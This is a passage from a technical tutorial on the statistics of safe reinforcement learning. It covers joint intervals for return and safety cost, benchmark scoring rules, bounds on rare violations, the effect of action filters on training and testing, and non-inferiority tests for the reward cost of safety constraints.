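We can calculate the bias if return and safety cost follow bell curves with a correlation r across runs. Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of the safety cost, and σ_r the standard deviation of the return. Keeping only the runs within the limit shifts the expected average return by

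$$-\,r\,\sigma_r\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{d-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of it below z. Lagrangian methods steer the safety cost towards the limit, so μ_c is often close to d and z is close to 0. The fraction is then 0.80. With r = 0.6 and σ_r = 4, the average return comes out 1.9 too low, and extra runs don't reduce this error.

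Patterson and colleagues point out that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform badly, because researchers have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers have no such knowledge about their agents, so they should be cautious about dropping outliers.

Selecting runs is legitimate if the deployment plan includes the same selection. For example, a company may intend to train agents, test each one and reject those that fail. The experimenter should then measure performance by the average return of the accepted agents, and also report how many agents were trained for each one accepted. The accepted agents need a second test on new episodes, because some will have passed the first by luck.

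### Resampling reward and safety cost together

The bootstrap described earlier extends easily to two outcomes. Each time the analyst draws a seed, they include both agents' return and safety cost from that seed. Every resample then gives a reward gap and an average safety cost calculated from the same seeds.

In the five-run example, a resample stays within the limit only if it contains the unsafe run at most once. The constrained agent's return averages 17.2 in the 74% of resamples that stay within the limit and 20.2 in the 26% that exceed it. Separate intervals for return and safety cost would not show this link, so a reader might assume that the agent can achieve the higher returns at the lower safety costs. The 74% is only a rough guide because a bootstrap from five runs is unreliable.

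Two separate 95% intervals also don't give 95% confidence in both results. They are guaranteed to cover both true values only 90% of the time. One remedy is to compute two 97.5% intervals, which together form a rectangle with at least 95% coverage. Another is an ellipse, which takes account of the correlation. Let v̄ be the pair of averages (reward gap and safety cost), v the true pair, and S the covariance matrix of the two outcomes across n seeds. The 95% region contains every v for which

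$$n\,(\bar v - v)^{\top} S^{-1} (\bar v - v) \;\le\; \frac{2(n-1)}{n-2}\,F_{2,\,n-2}$$

where F is the 95% point of the F-distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. With ten seeds, the ellipse covers less area than the rectangle once the correlation between the outcomes exceeds about 0.4.

The natural plot has safety cost on the horizontal axis and the reward gap on the vertical axis. It shows a dot for every seed, the joint region, and a vertical line at the limit. If the region crosses the line, we can't tell from the data whether the algorithm meets its limit on average. The dots matter as much as the region, because an outlier such as the run at 60 can make an elliptical region misleading.

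### Comparing methods at equal safety

A method that exceeds its safety limit appears to lose little reward because unsafe behaviour often earns reward. CPO's high score on Safety Gym, described earlier, came with more than half of PPO's excess safety cost. The loss can also be overstated when a method stays well below its limit. On the second level of Point Goal, Tomilin and colleagues report a safety cost of only 7.3 for PPO-Lagrangian under a limit of 25. The reward gap of −13.3 calculated earlier for this task is therefore the loss at a safety cost of 7.3, and part of it comes from the agent being safer than the limit required.

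Training two methods with the same limit doesn't make them equally safe. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained several constrained methods with limits of 0 and 15. On their version of Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian completed 79% of its episodes without a violation under the limit of 0 and 82% under the looser limit of 15. With five seeds, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the looser limit did not produce the expected drop in safety.

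A fairer comparison trains one method at several limits and fits its return against the safety cost it actually achieved. Here are invented results for methods A and B:

| Method | Limit | Achieved safety cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 14 | 40 |
| A | 25 | 24 | 50 |
| A | 35 | 36 | 57 |
| B | 25 | 33 | 54 |

At the common limit of 25, B appears to be better by 4. But A's return rises by 7 between safety costs of 24 and 36, a slope b of 0.58 per unit, and B's safety cost is 9 units higher than A's. The difference at equal safety is

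$$(\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A) - b\,(\bar C_B - \bar C_A) = 4 - 0.58 \times 9 \approx -1.25$$

where Ȳ is the average return and C̄ the average safety cost. B is therefore slightly worse than A at a safety cost of 33.

The coin toss described earlier can reach any point on the straight line between two of A's results, but only if the limit applies to the average safety cost. It doesn't justify extending the line beyond the range of safety costs tested. To compute a confidence interval, the analyst should repeat the whole calculation, including the slope, in every resample.

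Wagner and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their method has a setting that controls how much weight each update gives to safety. They varied this setting and plotted return against the probability of a safe episode, which gave an almost straight line. Most of the other methods fell below it. A line is much stronger evidence than one point per method, although they did not run the same sweep on the other methods.

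An unconstrained baseline usually can't be compared with a constrained agent at equal safety, because the constraints are meant to make the agent safer. In that case, the reward gap should appear next to both agents' safety costs.

### The share of safe runs

The experimenter should also report how many runs met the limit, with a confidence interval for the share of all runs that would meet it. If 8 of 10 runs meet the limit, the exact 95% interval is about 44% to 97%. If the true share were 44%, eight or more of ten runs would meet the limit only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, eight or fewer would do so about as rarely. Even if all 10 runs meet the limit, the interval is 69% to 100%.

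This share can be misleading for a method that keeps its safety cost close to the limit. If the limit is 25 and every run has a safety cost between 24.5 and 25.5, about half of the runs may count as unsafe, though none is far over. A developer who needs nearly all runs to pass can train with a stricter limit, such as 20, and judge the results against 25. The reward gap will then include the reward lost to the stricter limit.

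### Violations too rare to observe

Some unsafe events are so serious that the acceptable rate is close to zero, and a test may not contain any. Suppose an agent completes N independent episodes without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per episode is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

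Tomilin and colleagues use 128 episodes per agent. Even if an agent completes all 128 without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. Both figures assume that the episodes are independent, which they aren't if the simulator carries information over from one to the next.

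This bound applies only to the tested agent, not to the algorithm that trained it. Suppose ten training runs each produce an agent that completes 128 episodes without a crash. Pooling all 1,280 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the crash rate. But if, on average, one training run in ten produces an agent that crashes in half of its episodes, the algorithm's average crash rate is 5%, about twenty times the bound. Ten runs have a 35% chance of including no such agent. With 95% confidence, ten clean runs rule out only the possibility that more than 26% of runs produce such agents.

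The worst observed run gives a similar bound. As calculated earlier, we need 29 runs to be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs will do better than the worst one seen. Ten runs give only 65% confidence, and 20 give 88%. These figures apply to one outcome, either return or safety cost. If we want at least 90% of future runs to have both a return above the lowest observed and a safety cost below the highest observed, 29 runs give only about 80% confidence, and we need 46 for 95%.

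Such a range is a tolerance interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend these intervals for describing how much agents vary, and show one for 50 runs of DQN that covers 90% of agents with 95% confidence. More runs bring a tolerance interval closer to the true spread between agents, so it is more useful than a confidence interval to someone who will deploy a single agent.

### What published scoring rules conceal

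Benchmarks often combine return and safety in a ranking. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the safety limit below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet the limit, one beats another only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. An agent that stands still and has no unsafe interactions therefore outranks an agent with an excellent return whose safety cost of 25.1 exceeds the limit.

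The rule also leaves many pairs unranked. If we count both Lagrangian methods as meeting the limit, the rule ranks neither above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return but PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. This is reasonable, since choosing between them requires a judgement about how much safety during training is worth. Another weakness, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge, is that a run with large swings in safety cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

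Their violation score improves on an average safety cost because it measures each run's excess before averaging. In the five-run example, the run at 60 exceeds the limit by 35, so the average excess is 7, even though the average cost is below the limit. But random errors also raise this score. If every agent's true safety cost is exactly 25 and the measurements have a standard deviation of 5, the average excess will be about 2. Ray and colleagues accept a violation "within noise of zero", but they publish their scores without the intervals needed to check this.

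In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues count the tasks on which each method is safe and the tasks it wins. A method is safe if its average safety cost over ten runs is below 25, and it wins if it has the highest return among the safe methods. P3O has the most wins over all tasks and levels, with 8, followed by FOCOPS with 6.

This order depends on very small differences in safety cost. FOCOPS had the highest return of all eight methods on every level of Point Goal, but it won only the second:

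| Point Goal level | FOCOPS return | FOCOPS safety cost | Winner | Winner's return | Winner's safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2 | 25.1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 24.6 | FOCOPS | 73.3 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 26.6 | P3O | 56.0 | 23.5 |

If FOCOPS had kept the same returns with safety costs 0.2 lower on the first level and 1.7 lower on the third, it would lead P3O by 8 wins to 7. If the interval half-width of about 5% mentioned earlier also applies to safety cost, the interval on the first level is about ±1.25, which is too wide to distinguish 25.1 from 24.9.

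Counting wins also hides how large they are. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk while keeping all but its two centre feet off the ground, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because the other safe methods scored 0.0. Unconstrained PPO scored 15.6, so none of the safe methods learned the task. The percentage of tasks on which a method is safe can mislead in the same way, since a robot that barely moves is safe on most tasks.

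Wagner and colleagues aim for no violations at all, so they judge each episode separately. The safety probability is the share of episodes with a safety cost of zero. The safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every unsafe episode to 0:

$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$$

R_i and C_i are the return and safety cost of episode i, and the last factor is 1 if the episode is safe and 0 otherwise. These are four of their results on Point Goal, all averaged over five seeds. SB-TRPO is their own method, and CUP is another constrained algorithm:

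| Method | Return | Safety cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 0.86 |

The safe reward corrects the most obvious error, since CUP no longer looks three times as good as SB-TRPO. But it assigns every unsafe episode a return of 0, which is an arbitrary penalty. CPO's returns are mostly negative, so counting its unsafe episodes as 0 improves its score from −1.5 to −1.3.

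The choice of zero point for the return can change the ranking. Adding 10 points to every episode's return would make no agent better or worse at the task, but it would raise each agent's safe reward by 10 times its safety probability. FOCOPS leads in the table, but SB-TRPO would then score 8.4 and FOCOPS 5.6. Wagner and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting both measures and highlighting the best safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%.

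Both measures also ignore severity. An episode with one brief contact counts the same as one with hundreds, so papers should also report the average safety cost. Whichever of these rules they use, they should still show return and safety cost for every run.

### What statistical model checking adds

Statistical model checking tests whether a system has a stated property, such as a crash probability below 1%, by simulating it many times. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explains that the method estimates the property and the possible error in that estimate. In deep statistical model checking, the version for neural networks, the trained policy chooses the actions during simulation. The original tools needed a formal model of the task, which most reinforcement-learning environments lack.

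PyDSMC removes this requirement. Its PyPI page describes it as a Python library that works with any environment that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement-learning tasks. Sauer let the tool choose a suitable statistical method for each measure and simulate until the 95% interval was within 2.5% of the estimate on either side or six hours had passed.

A relative precision of 2.5% is easy to reach for common events but takes far more episodes for rare ones. Estimating a crash probability of 40% that precisely takes about 9,200 episodes by the usual bell-curve approximation, while estimating one of 1% takes about 608,000. If no crash occurs, no relative precision is possible, and the 3/N bound is more useful.

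Sauer trained each algorithm with five seeds but ran PyDSMC only on the best resulting agent. On a racing task, the selected PPO-Lagrangian agent tested as safe. But the safety cost had varied greatly between the five seeds during training, and Sauer suspects that most of the other agents had not learned safe behaviour. PyDSMC's interval is valid for the tested agent, but it is not a result about PPO-Lagrangian in general.

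The choice of measures also matters. On the obstacle task, an algorithm called SEditor had the same return as CPO and was also safe, but it never reached the goal. It drove around the obstacle and stopped at a spot nearby. Sauer found this by also measuring completed tasks and episode lengths. With five measures at 95% confidence each, the probability that all five intervals are right is guaranteed only to be at least 75%. Setting each to 99% would raise that minimum to 95%.

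PyDSMC is therefore best for a final check of the agent to be deployed. To learn about an algorithm, an experimenter can run the same check on every agent trained with it and treat each result as one observation.

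## Measuring filters that override the agent's actions

An action filter is harder to evaluate than a penalty because it can change both the experience the agent learns from during training and the behaviour that is scored during testing. An agent that scores well with its filter on may have learned the task well, or the filter may be correcting its mistakes.

### Replacement, projection and masking

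*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of filter. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a backup controller. Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

Suppose a steering command can range from −10 to 10, only −5 to 5 is currently safe, and the agent proposes 8. A replacement filter might execute 0 or a random value between −5 and 5, while projection executes 5. Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous actions scales the whole range down to the safe one, so 8 becomes 4, and a proposal of 2, which was already safe, becomes 1. The other two filters would leave the 2 unchanged.

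The simplest approach after an override is to store the proposed action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced. The filter then acts as part of the environment, and proposing 8 seems to have the consequences of steering at 5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a drawback, which it calls action aliasing. Projection turns 6, 8 and 10 into 5, so all three earn the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. This is harmless while the filter is on, but the agent may steer at 10 without it.

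One remedy is to penalize the agent during training whenever the filter intervenes. Another is to store the executed action instead of the proposed one. This suits algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, but PPO is designed to learn from actions its current policy chose. When Krasowski and colleagues trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor with a replacement filter, the filter overrode 23% of test actions after training on the proposed actions and 86% after training on the executed ones.

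### Four combinations of training and testing

An experimenter can train agents with or without the filter and then test each of them with or without it. Let J₁₀ be the average return of agents trained with the filter and tested without it, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Each practical question needs a different pair:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does adding the filter to a finished agent change its return? | J₀₁ − J₀₀ |
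| If the filter will stay on, should training use it too? | J₁₁ − J₀₁ |
| If the filter will come off, did training with it help? | J₁₀ − J₀₀ |
| How much do agents trained with the filter rely on it? | J₁₁ − J₁₀ |
| What is the total effect of using the filter throughout? | J₁₁ − J₀₀ |

A large J₁₁ − J₁₀ does not prove that training with the filter made the agents dependent on it, because agents trained without it might benefit just as much from having it on. The effect of training on dependence is the difference between the two benefits:

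$$(J_{11} - J_{10}) - (J_{01} - J_{00})$$

Testing all four combinations of training and evaluation with the filter on or off takes only two sets of training runs, because each agent can be evaluated both ways. The analyst can then compute a confidence interval from the difference between each agent's two scores. Comparisons between agents trained with and without the filter still include the full variation between training runs.

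### The 880-agent experiment

Hamilton and colleagues tested every agent both with and without a filter. They trained 880 agents, ten seeds in each of 88 settings, using PPO and SAC. One task was to balance a pendulum, and the others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions without approaching too fast. They compared five ways of training:

- without a filter
- without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking the safety rules
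- with a filter
- with a filter and a penalty for each intervention
- with a filter, storing the executed action

The simplex filters replace the agent's action with one from a backup controller. The other filters, like projection, change the action only as much as needed to keep the spacecraft safe. Each kind came in an explicit version, which uses a safe region defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the spacecraft safe.

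The pendulum was too easy to reveal much about dependence. PPO agents trained with the filter scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether it was on or off, unless training had stored the executed actions. SAC rarely managed to dock at all, with a success rate of at most about 11%, so the informative results come from PPO in the docking tasks. These are the four combinations for two-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter and no penalties in training:

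| Training | Return, filter off | Return, filter on | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | −22.11 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| With filter | −22.39 | 2.02 | 0.34 | 0.92 |

When the filter is off, return falls by 23.8 points for the agents in the first row, which trained without it, and by 24.4 points for those in the second row, which trained with it. Training with the filter therefore added only 0.6 points to the drop, and neither group had learned to respect the speed limit. Hamilton and colleagues nevertheless cite the second row as an example of learned dependence, which they write can arise only in agents trained with a filter.

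Most of this drop also comes from speeding penalties rather than lost task reward. The test scores include these penalties even for agents that trained without them. An agent can earn at most about 2.6 points from approaching and docking and lose at most about 2.3 by failing, so at least 20 of the 24.4 points are speeding penalties, which do not belong in the reward gap. The success rate, which falls from 0.92 to 0.34, is a better measure of how much the agents relied on the filter to do the task.

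### When a penalty prevents dependence

In three-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter, agents penalised for interventions scored 2.04 with the filter on and 2.07 with it off. They had learned to act safely by themselves, and the filter intervened only once in 1,000 test episodes.

The same penalty did not work in two dimensions, where removing the filter lowered the return from 1.82 to −17.99. The penalty may have been too small, at 0.001 points per intervention. These agents triggered about 108 interventions per episode, which reduced their return by only 0.11 points, compared with a bonus of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

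Overall, they found that training worked best without a filter but with a penalty for breaking the rules. Training with a filter and a penalty for interventions came second. They judged each method mainly by how well its agents performed without a filter, so the ranking is most useful to someone who plans to remove the filter.

If the filter will stay on after training, training the agent with it seems to work better. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with a filter had the highest success rate for each of the four filters, though for one filter the margin was only 0.01. With the implicit projection filter, agents trained with the filter and no penalty succeeded at a rate of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for agents trained with only a penalty for breaking the rules.

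However, the agents with a success rate of 0.96 had an average return of −17.5 even with the filter on. Interventions lowered their return by only 0.3 points per episode, so nearly all of the loss must come from speeding. The filter apparently did not enforce the speed limit that the score used. Experimenters should therefore count violations with the filter on instead of assuming there are none.

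### Intervention rate

The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the filter changes the agent's action. Without this rate, a score measured with the filter on is hard to interpret. In three-dimensional docking with the implicit projection filter, the three groups of PPO agents trained with the filter had exactly the same average return (−10.4772), episode length and success rate, because the filter had overridden practically every action. These scores therefore reflect the filter's behavior and don't show how training affected the agents.

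An agent with a low override rate may still need its filter, because a single override may prevent a crash. Rates are also not always comparable. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues report the size of the safe action set relative to its size at the target position, which is a different measure from the one they use for replacement and projection.

### How much dependence varies between seeds

Standard deviations of success rates cannot show whether chance determines which agents become dependent on the filter, although Hamilton and colleagues cite the larger standard deviations without the filter as evidence that it does. The published value for a success rate of 0.34 is 0.47, which is √(0.34 × 0.66), the standard deviation of any outcome that happens 34% of the time. It would be the same whether every agent docked in a third of its episodes or a third of the agents always docked and the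 others never did.

Their baselines provide better evidence. For two-dimensional docking, they trained four groups of ten PPO agents without a filter or penalty, one group for comparison with each filter. The groups differ only by chance, yet their average success rates without a filter were 0.47, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20. The standard deviation of these averages is 0.12, about eight times what random variation in the test episodes could produce. Since each average covers ten agents, multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation of about 0.38 between single agents, which suggests that some docked in most episodes and others in hardly any.

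Each group has a standard error of 0.12, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.17. The difference between 0.27 and 0.34 in the table above could therefore easily be due to chance. We cannot calculate a similar figure for how dependence varies between seeds, because the study does not give the scores of individual agents. Publishing each agent's score with the filter on and off would show this variation.

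### Testing a claim that filters raise reward

Krasowski and colleagues trained TD3, SAC, DQN, and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions, using ten seeds for each. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to keep a simulated quadrotor near a fixed point. On average, agents with replacement earned more reward than those with projection or masking. When training included a penalty for interventions, agents with replacement and agents with projection both earned more reward, not counting the penalty, than the unfiltered agents did on average.

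The average hides large differences between algorithms. These are the quadrotor rewards after training for four of the five, where values closer to zero are better:

| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement with penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.28 | 0.58 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.21 | 0.69 |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 | 0.73 |

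The average gain of 0.50 combines three large gains with one of zero. The three algorithms that gained had failed at the task without a filter, with violation rates of 94% to 96%. Discrete PPO learned the task without a filter and had no violations, and adding a filter did not increase its reward. Its unfiltered reward of −0.11 was also higher than that of any filtered agent trained with the other three algorithms. The filter therefore seems to have helped where training had failed, rather than raising the reward that a well-trained agent can reach.

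Replacement's lead over projection without penalties also comes mostly from one algorithm. The lead averages 0.06 over these four algorithms, but it is 0.21 with discrete PPO and averages 0.01 over the other three. With continuous PPO, projection did better.

The standard deviations in the experiment's table of final results describe variation across 30 test episodes, not between the ten training runs, so we can't compute a confidence interval for the gain. On the pendulum, unfiltered TD3, DQN and discrete PPO scored −0.07 or −0.08 with no violations, which left little room for improvement. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a target, and the filter keeps it in a safe region around that target. A filter may help much less when the agent has to travel somewhere.

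The comparison also uses only J₁₁ and J₀₀, so the filter is either on in both training and testing or off in both. Part of the gain could come from having the filter on during the test. Turning it on when testing the agents trained without it would have shown how much.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and tested it in 1,000 random environments. Their filter projects unsafe actions, and their penalty also grows with the size of the correction:

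| Training | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 51.4% | – |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Penalty only | 91.9% | – |
| Filter and penalty | 92.7% | 99.0% |

With the filter off, agents trained with only the filter did worse than agents trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for interventions. This is the harm we would expect from action aliasing. Adding the penalty removed nearly all of the agents' dependence on the filter, which supports Hamilton and colleagues' recommendation to penalise interventions.

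For agents trained with a penalty, adding the filter during training made little difference when they were tested without it. The gain from 91.9% to 92.7% is smaller than its standard error, which is 1.2 points from the choice of test environments alone. When the robot's movements were noisy, the gain was larger, from 87.6% to 91.7%. Yang and colleagues do not state how many training runs these figures represent, so they may not hold for new seeds. They also did not test the filter on agents trained without it, so it is unclear whether reaching 98.8% requires training with the filter or whether adding it after training might work as well.

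*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the best safe return. The proof uses an ideal filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the agent to a state from which the agent might be unable to stay safe. A policy that is already safe passes through unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. Every other policy becomes safe once the filter corrects it, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe policy.

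The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, not with the best policy of any kind. The price of the constraint, as defined earlier, therefore remains. A filter that also blocks some safe actions may add a further loss:

$$J^* - J^*_{\text{filter}} = \underbrace{(J^* - J^*_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{price of safety}} + \underbrace{(J^*_{\text{safe}} - J^*_{\text{filter}})}_{\text{excess caution}}$$

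Oh and colleagues compared SAC with and without filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds for each. Returns were about equal when a car had to reach a goal. When the car had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall, the agent whose filter simulated future steps earned clearly more than unfiltered SAC and had no violations. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, did not produce a similar gain. Since the agent with the simulating filter earned more without ever touching the wall, unfiltered SAC must have fallen short of the best return it could have reached.

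*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) also reports that a drifting car learned faster and earned a higher average reward with a filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains competing robots with their filters on and no penalty for interventions. That is reasonable if the filters will always stay on, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that removing them later would be risky.

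### Why a filter can raise reward

Filtered agents may score higher simply because their episodes last longer, since many tasks end an episode at the first violation. Let L be the average episode length and r the total return divided by the total number of steps, with subscripts 1 and 0 for the filter on and off. The difference in return then splits exactly into two parts:

$$J_1 - J_0 = \underbrace{r_0\,(L_1 - L_0)}_{\text{longer episodes}} + \underbrace{L_1\,(r_1 - r_0)}_{\text{reward per step}}$$

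One group of Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum agents, trained with PPO on the executed actions, scored 851 with the filter on and 307 with it off. The filter kept the pendulum up for longer, so episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 65, but it reduced the reward per step from 4.74 to 4.25. The longer episodes added 640 points, and the lower reward per step subtracted 97.

A filter can also make training more efficient. An unfiltered agent may spend much of its training hitting walls, while a filtered agent spends that time on behaviour that could be useful later. Oh and colleagues suggest this explains their gain on the circle task, where driving faster makes an exploring car more likely to hit the wall. But their unfiltered episodes ended at the first violation, which could also explain the gain.

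An experiment with three groups can separate these explanations. Group A trains with the filter. Groups B and C train without it, but episodes in group B end at the first violation, while those in group C continue. If a crash makes it impossible to continue, the simulator can return the vehicle to its last safe position. All three groups train for the same number of steps and are tested with the filter on, so differences in their scores come from training.

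Suppose groups A, B and C score 50, 38 and 47. The gap of 9 between C and B is the effect of ending episodes early during training. The gap of 3 between A and C is the effect of avoiding unsafe exploration. The gap between C and B can also be negative, because ending an episode teaches the agent to avoid violations.

The third possible explanation is that the filter does part of the task itself, as it may have done for Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor. To check this, the experimenter can run the filter with an untrained agent that proposes random actions. If the trained agent scores 50 with the filter and the random one scores 45, most of the performance comes from the filter.

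## What may be claimed and how to report it

An interval for the reward gap can support one of four conclusions, each of which needs its own test: safety constraints reduce reward, they reduce it little or not at all, they increase it, or the data are inconclusive.

### Four claims and their tests

To claim that safety costs little, the experimenter needs a non-inferiority margin m, the largest loss of return that they agree to call negligible before seeing the data. In the example with five pairs of runs, the baseline averaged 26.0, so a margin of 10% is 2.6. The tests are then:

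| Claim | Where the 95% interval for the gap must lie | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs reward | Entirely below 0 | −4.88 to −2.52 |
| Safety costs little or nothing | Entirely above −2.6 | −1.4 to 0.9 |
| Safety raises reward | Entirely above 0 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| Undecided | On both sides of 0 and of −2.6 | −10.1 to 2.7 |

An interval from −1.8 to −0.4 supports the claims that safety constraints reduce reward and that the loss is negligible. Checking one 95% interval against all of these conditions needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the interval contains the true gap, every claim it supports is true.

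Statisticians call the test for "little or nothing" a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test is stricter and requires the whole interval to lie between −m and m. In Krishnamachari's example, a lightweight job scheduler should match a heavier one to within 2% of average latency. The interval for the difference runs from −1.1% to 1.4%, so the two are equivalent at that margin. Non-inferiority is usually enough for a safety mechanism, because a gain in performance is acceptable. Equivalence is the better test for checking code, because an agent with its multiplier held at zero should match the baseline.

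A claim that a safety constraint reduces performance only slightly also needs evidence that the agent is safe. A mechanism that never switches on has a reward gap of zero and would easily pass a non-inferiority test. The experimenter should therefore require both a reward gap within the margin and a safety cost within the limit. Requiring both doesn't raise the risk of a false claim, but it lowers the power. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, both will succeed only 64% of the time.

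A badly trained baseline also makes non-inferiority easier to show. In the invented task with fast and slow actions, one baseline reached 60 and the constrained agent 54. With a margin of 7, enough runs would establish that the constrained agent's return is less than 7 below this baseline's. That would be true of these two agents but very misleading about the task, because the constraint lowers the best attainable return by 45. A gain over such a baseline calls for the same caution.

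### Why a non-significant difference does not show absence of cost

A significance test assumes no performance gap between the constrained and unconstrained agents, and small experiments often fail to detect a real loss (see the discussion of power). If the true loss is 4 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 4, 82% of experiments with three pairs would find no significant loss, compared with about 20% of experiments with ten pairs. Researchers who treat "not significant" as "no loss" are therefore more likely to report that a constraint does not reduce performance when they train fewer agents.

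A non-inferiority test removes this incentive because it starts from the assumption that the loss is at least m. With a standard error SE for the estimated gap, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\hat\Delta + m}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

and the experimenter claims non-inferiority only if t exceeds the usual multiplier, such as 2.776 for five pairs. This is the same as requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to be above −m. Few runs make the standard error large, so a small experiment usually fails to show that safety costs little, as it should.

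The formula for the number of pairs given earlier also works here, with the detectable gap replaced by the distance between the true loss ℓ and the margin:

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma_D^2}{(m-\ell)^2}$$

With σ_D = 4 and a margin of m = 2.6, the comparison requires 21 pairs of runs if the mechanism causes no true loss, and 77 if the true loss is 1.3. Both counts include about two extra pairs to account for the t-distribution. If the true loss equals the margin, no number of runs will reliably establish the claim.

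### The two intervals from the five-pair example

The paired interval for the five-pair example runs from −4.88 to −2.52. All of it lies below zero, so the constrained agent loses reward. A fair summary is that the safety constraint reduces return by 2.5 to 4.9 points, or about 10% to 19% of the baseline's average, and that the loss may or may not exceed the margin, because −2.6 lies just inside the interval.

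The unpaired interval from the same ten returns runs from −10.1 to 2.7. It includes both a loss of 39% and a gain of 10%, so the only correct conclusion is that the data don't show whether the constraints reduce performance, even though many readers would expect to see this reported as "no significant cost".

The paired result misses the margin by only 0.08, and two other reasonable analyses would have led to a different conclusion:

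- Equivalence tests often use two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which correspond to a 90% interval. The 90% interval here is −4.61 to −2.79, so the loss exceeds the margin.
- The experimenter could define the margin as 10% of the baseline's true average instead of a fixed 2.6 points. The quantity to analyse is then the constrained agent's return minus 0.9 times the baseline's return on the same seed. It averages −1.10, with a 95% interval from −1.90 to −0.30, so the loss exceeds 10%.

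Either analysis would have been acceptable only if the experimenter had chosen it before seeing the near miss. The plan should therefore state the confidence level and whether the margin is a fixed number or a share of the baseline's return.

Krishnamachari recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor, rather than on a round number, which is harder to defend. A noise floor is a poor choice for a reward gap, because the margin would then grow with the variation between training runs, and an unstable algorithm may lose more reward and still pass. The margin, like the smallest gap worth detecting, should depend on how much the loss would matter to the people who use the agent.

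### Many methods, tasks and limits

Comparing each of the seven safe methods in the CRAX benchmark with PPO on eight tasks at three levels gives 168 reward gaps. If no method had an effect, testing every gap at the 5% level would still produce about eight significant results, roughly four losses and four gains. A researcher could find a convincing explanation for either set even though both arose by chance.

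The simplest protection is to choose a primary outcome in advance. Krishnamachari advises picking one metric tied to the main claim, adding a few secondary metrics, and reporting all the results, including unfavourable ones. For a safety mechanism, the primary outcome could be the reward gap on one task at one limit, or the average gap over all tasks. If the main claim depends only on this comparison, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

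If several comparisons matter equally, the experimenter should correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests k. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Suppose four methods have these p-values:

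| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | yes |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | no |

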